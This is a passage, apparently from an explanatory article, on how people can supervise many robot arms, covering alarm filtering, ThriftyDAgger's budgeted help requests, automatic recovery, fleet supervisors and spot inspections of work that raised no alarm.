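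One person can't approve every step of 20 arms, so a common compromise is to let a machine choose what the person sees. In the earlier example of 10,000 picks with 50 failures, a detector raised 543 alarms, 45 of them real. If a second program reviewed each alarm and was right 77% of the time, the average accuracy of the best model in *FailBench*, it would pass on about 35 real alarms and 115 false ones. At six seconds each, the crew chief could answer them in 15 minutes instead of 54, and almost one in four would be real, up from one in 12. But the crew chief would never hear about the other ten failures that the detector had caught. Even more would be missed if the reviewer had trouble with the same kinds of failure as the detector, or tended to judge picks successful.

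A designer can also start from how much time the person has. *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that has a robot call for help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. It measures unfamiliarity by running several versions of the policy and comparing their actions, and risk by a learned estimate of the chance of failure. It sets the thresholds for both to keep the number of calls within a chosen limit. Ten people played a memory game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs. With ThriftyDAgger, they did better at both tasks and had to intervene less than with the next-best alternatives. When called, they took control of the robot themselves, so their role changed from overseer to operator.

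The call has to come early enough for a crew chief to understand an unfamiliar scene and adjust to it. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes the requirement that a warning of automation failure should allow for the time a person needs to adjust.

Some designs let the machine try a repair before it calls a person. The program in *RoboMonitor* detected 15 of 18 failures while a real robot packed reels, with no false triggers, and automatic recovery fixed 13 of those 15. In a layered system, the two failed recoveries would go to a person, but the three undetected failures would not.

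*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) proposes a further level, with one supervisor for each robot and another for the fleet. The fleet supervisor would step in only for problems that involve several robots. This might have helped when robotaxis blocked each other in San Francisco and somebody needed to decide which car should move first.

A person who reviews only what a filter flags never sees the faults it misses, so someone also has to check work that raised no alarm. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system for a factory robot that solders motors. Its detectors cover eight known faults and either start an automatic recovery or call an operator. Staff also inspect finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes as they unload them. The developers added the detectors after the 108-motor factory run they report, so that run doesn't show how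 well the detectors and inspections work together.
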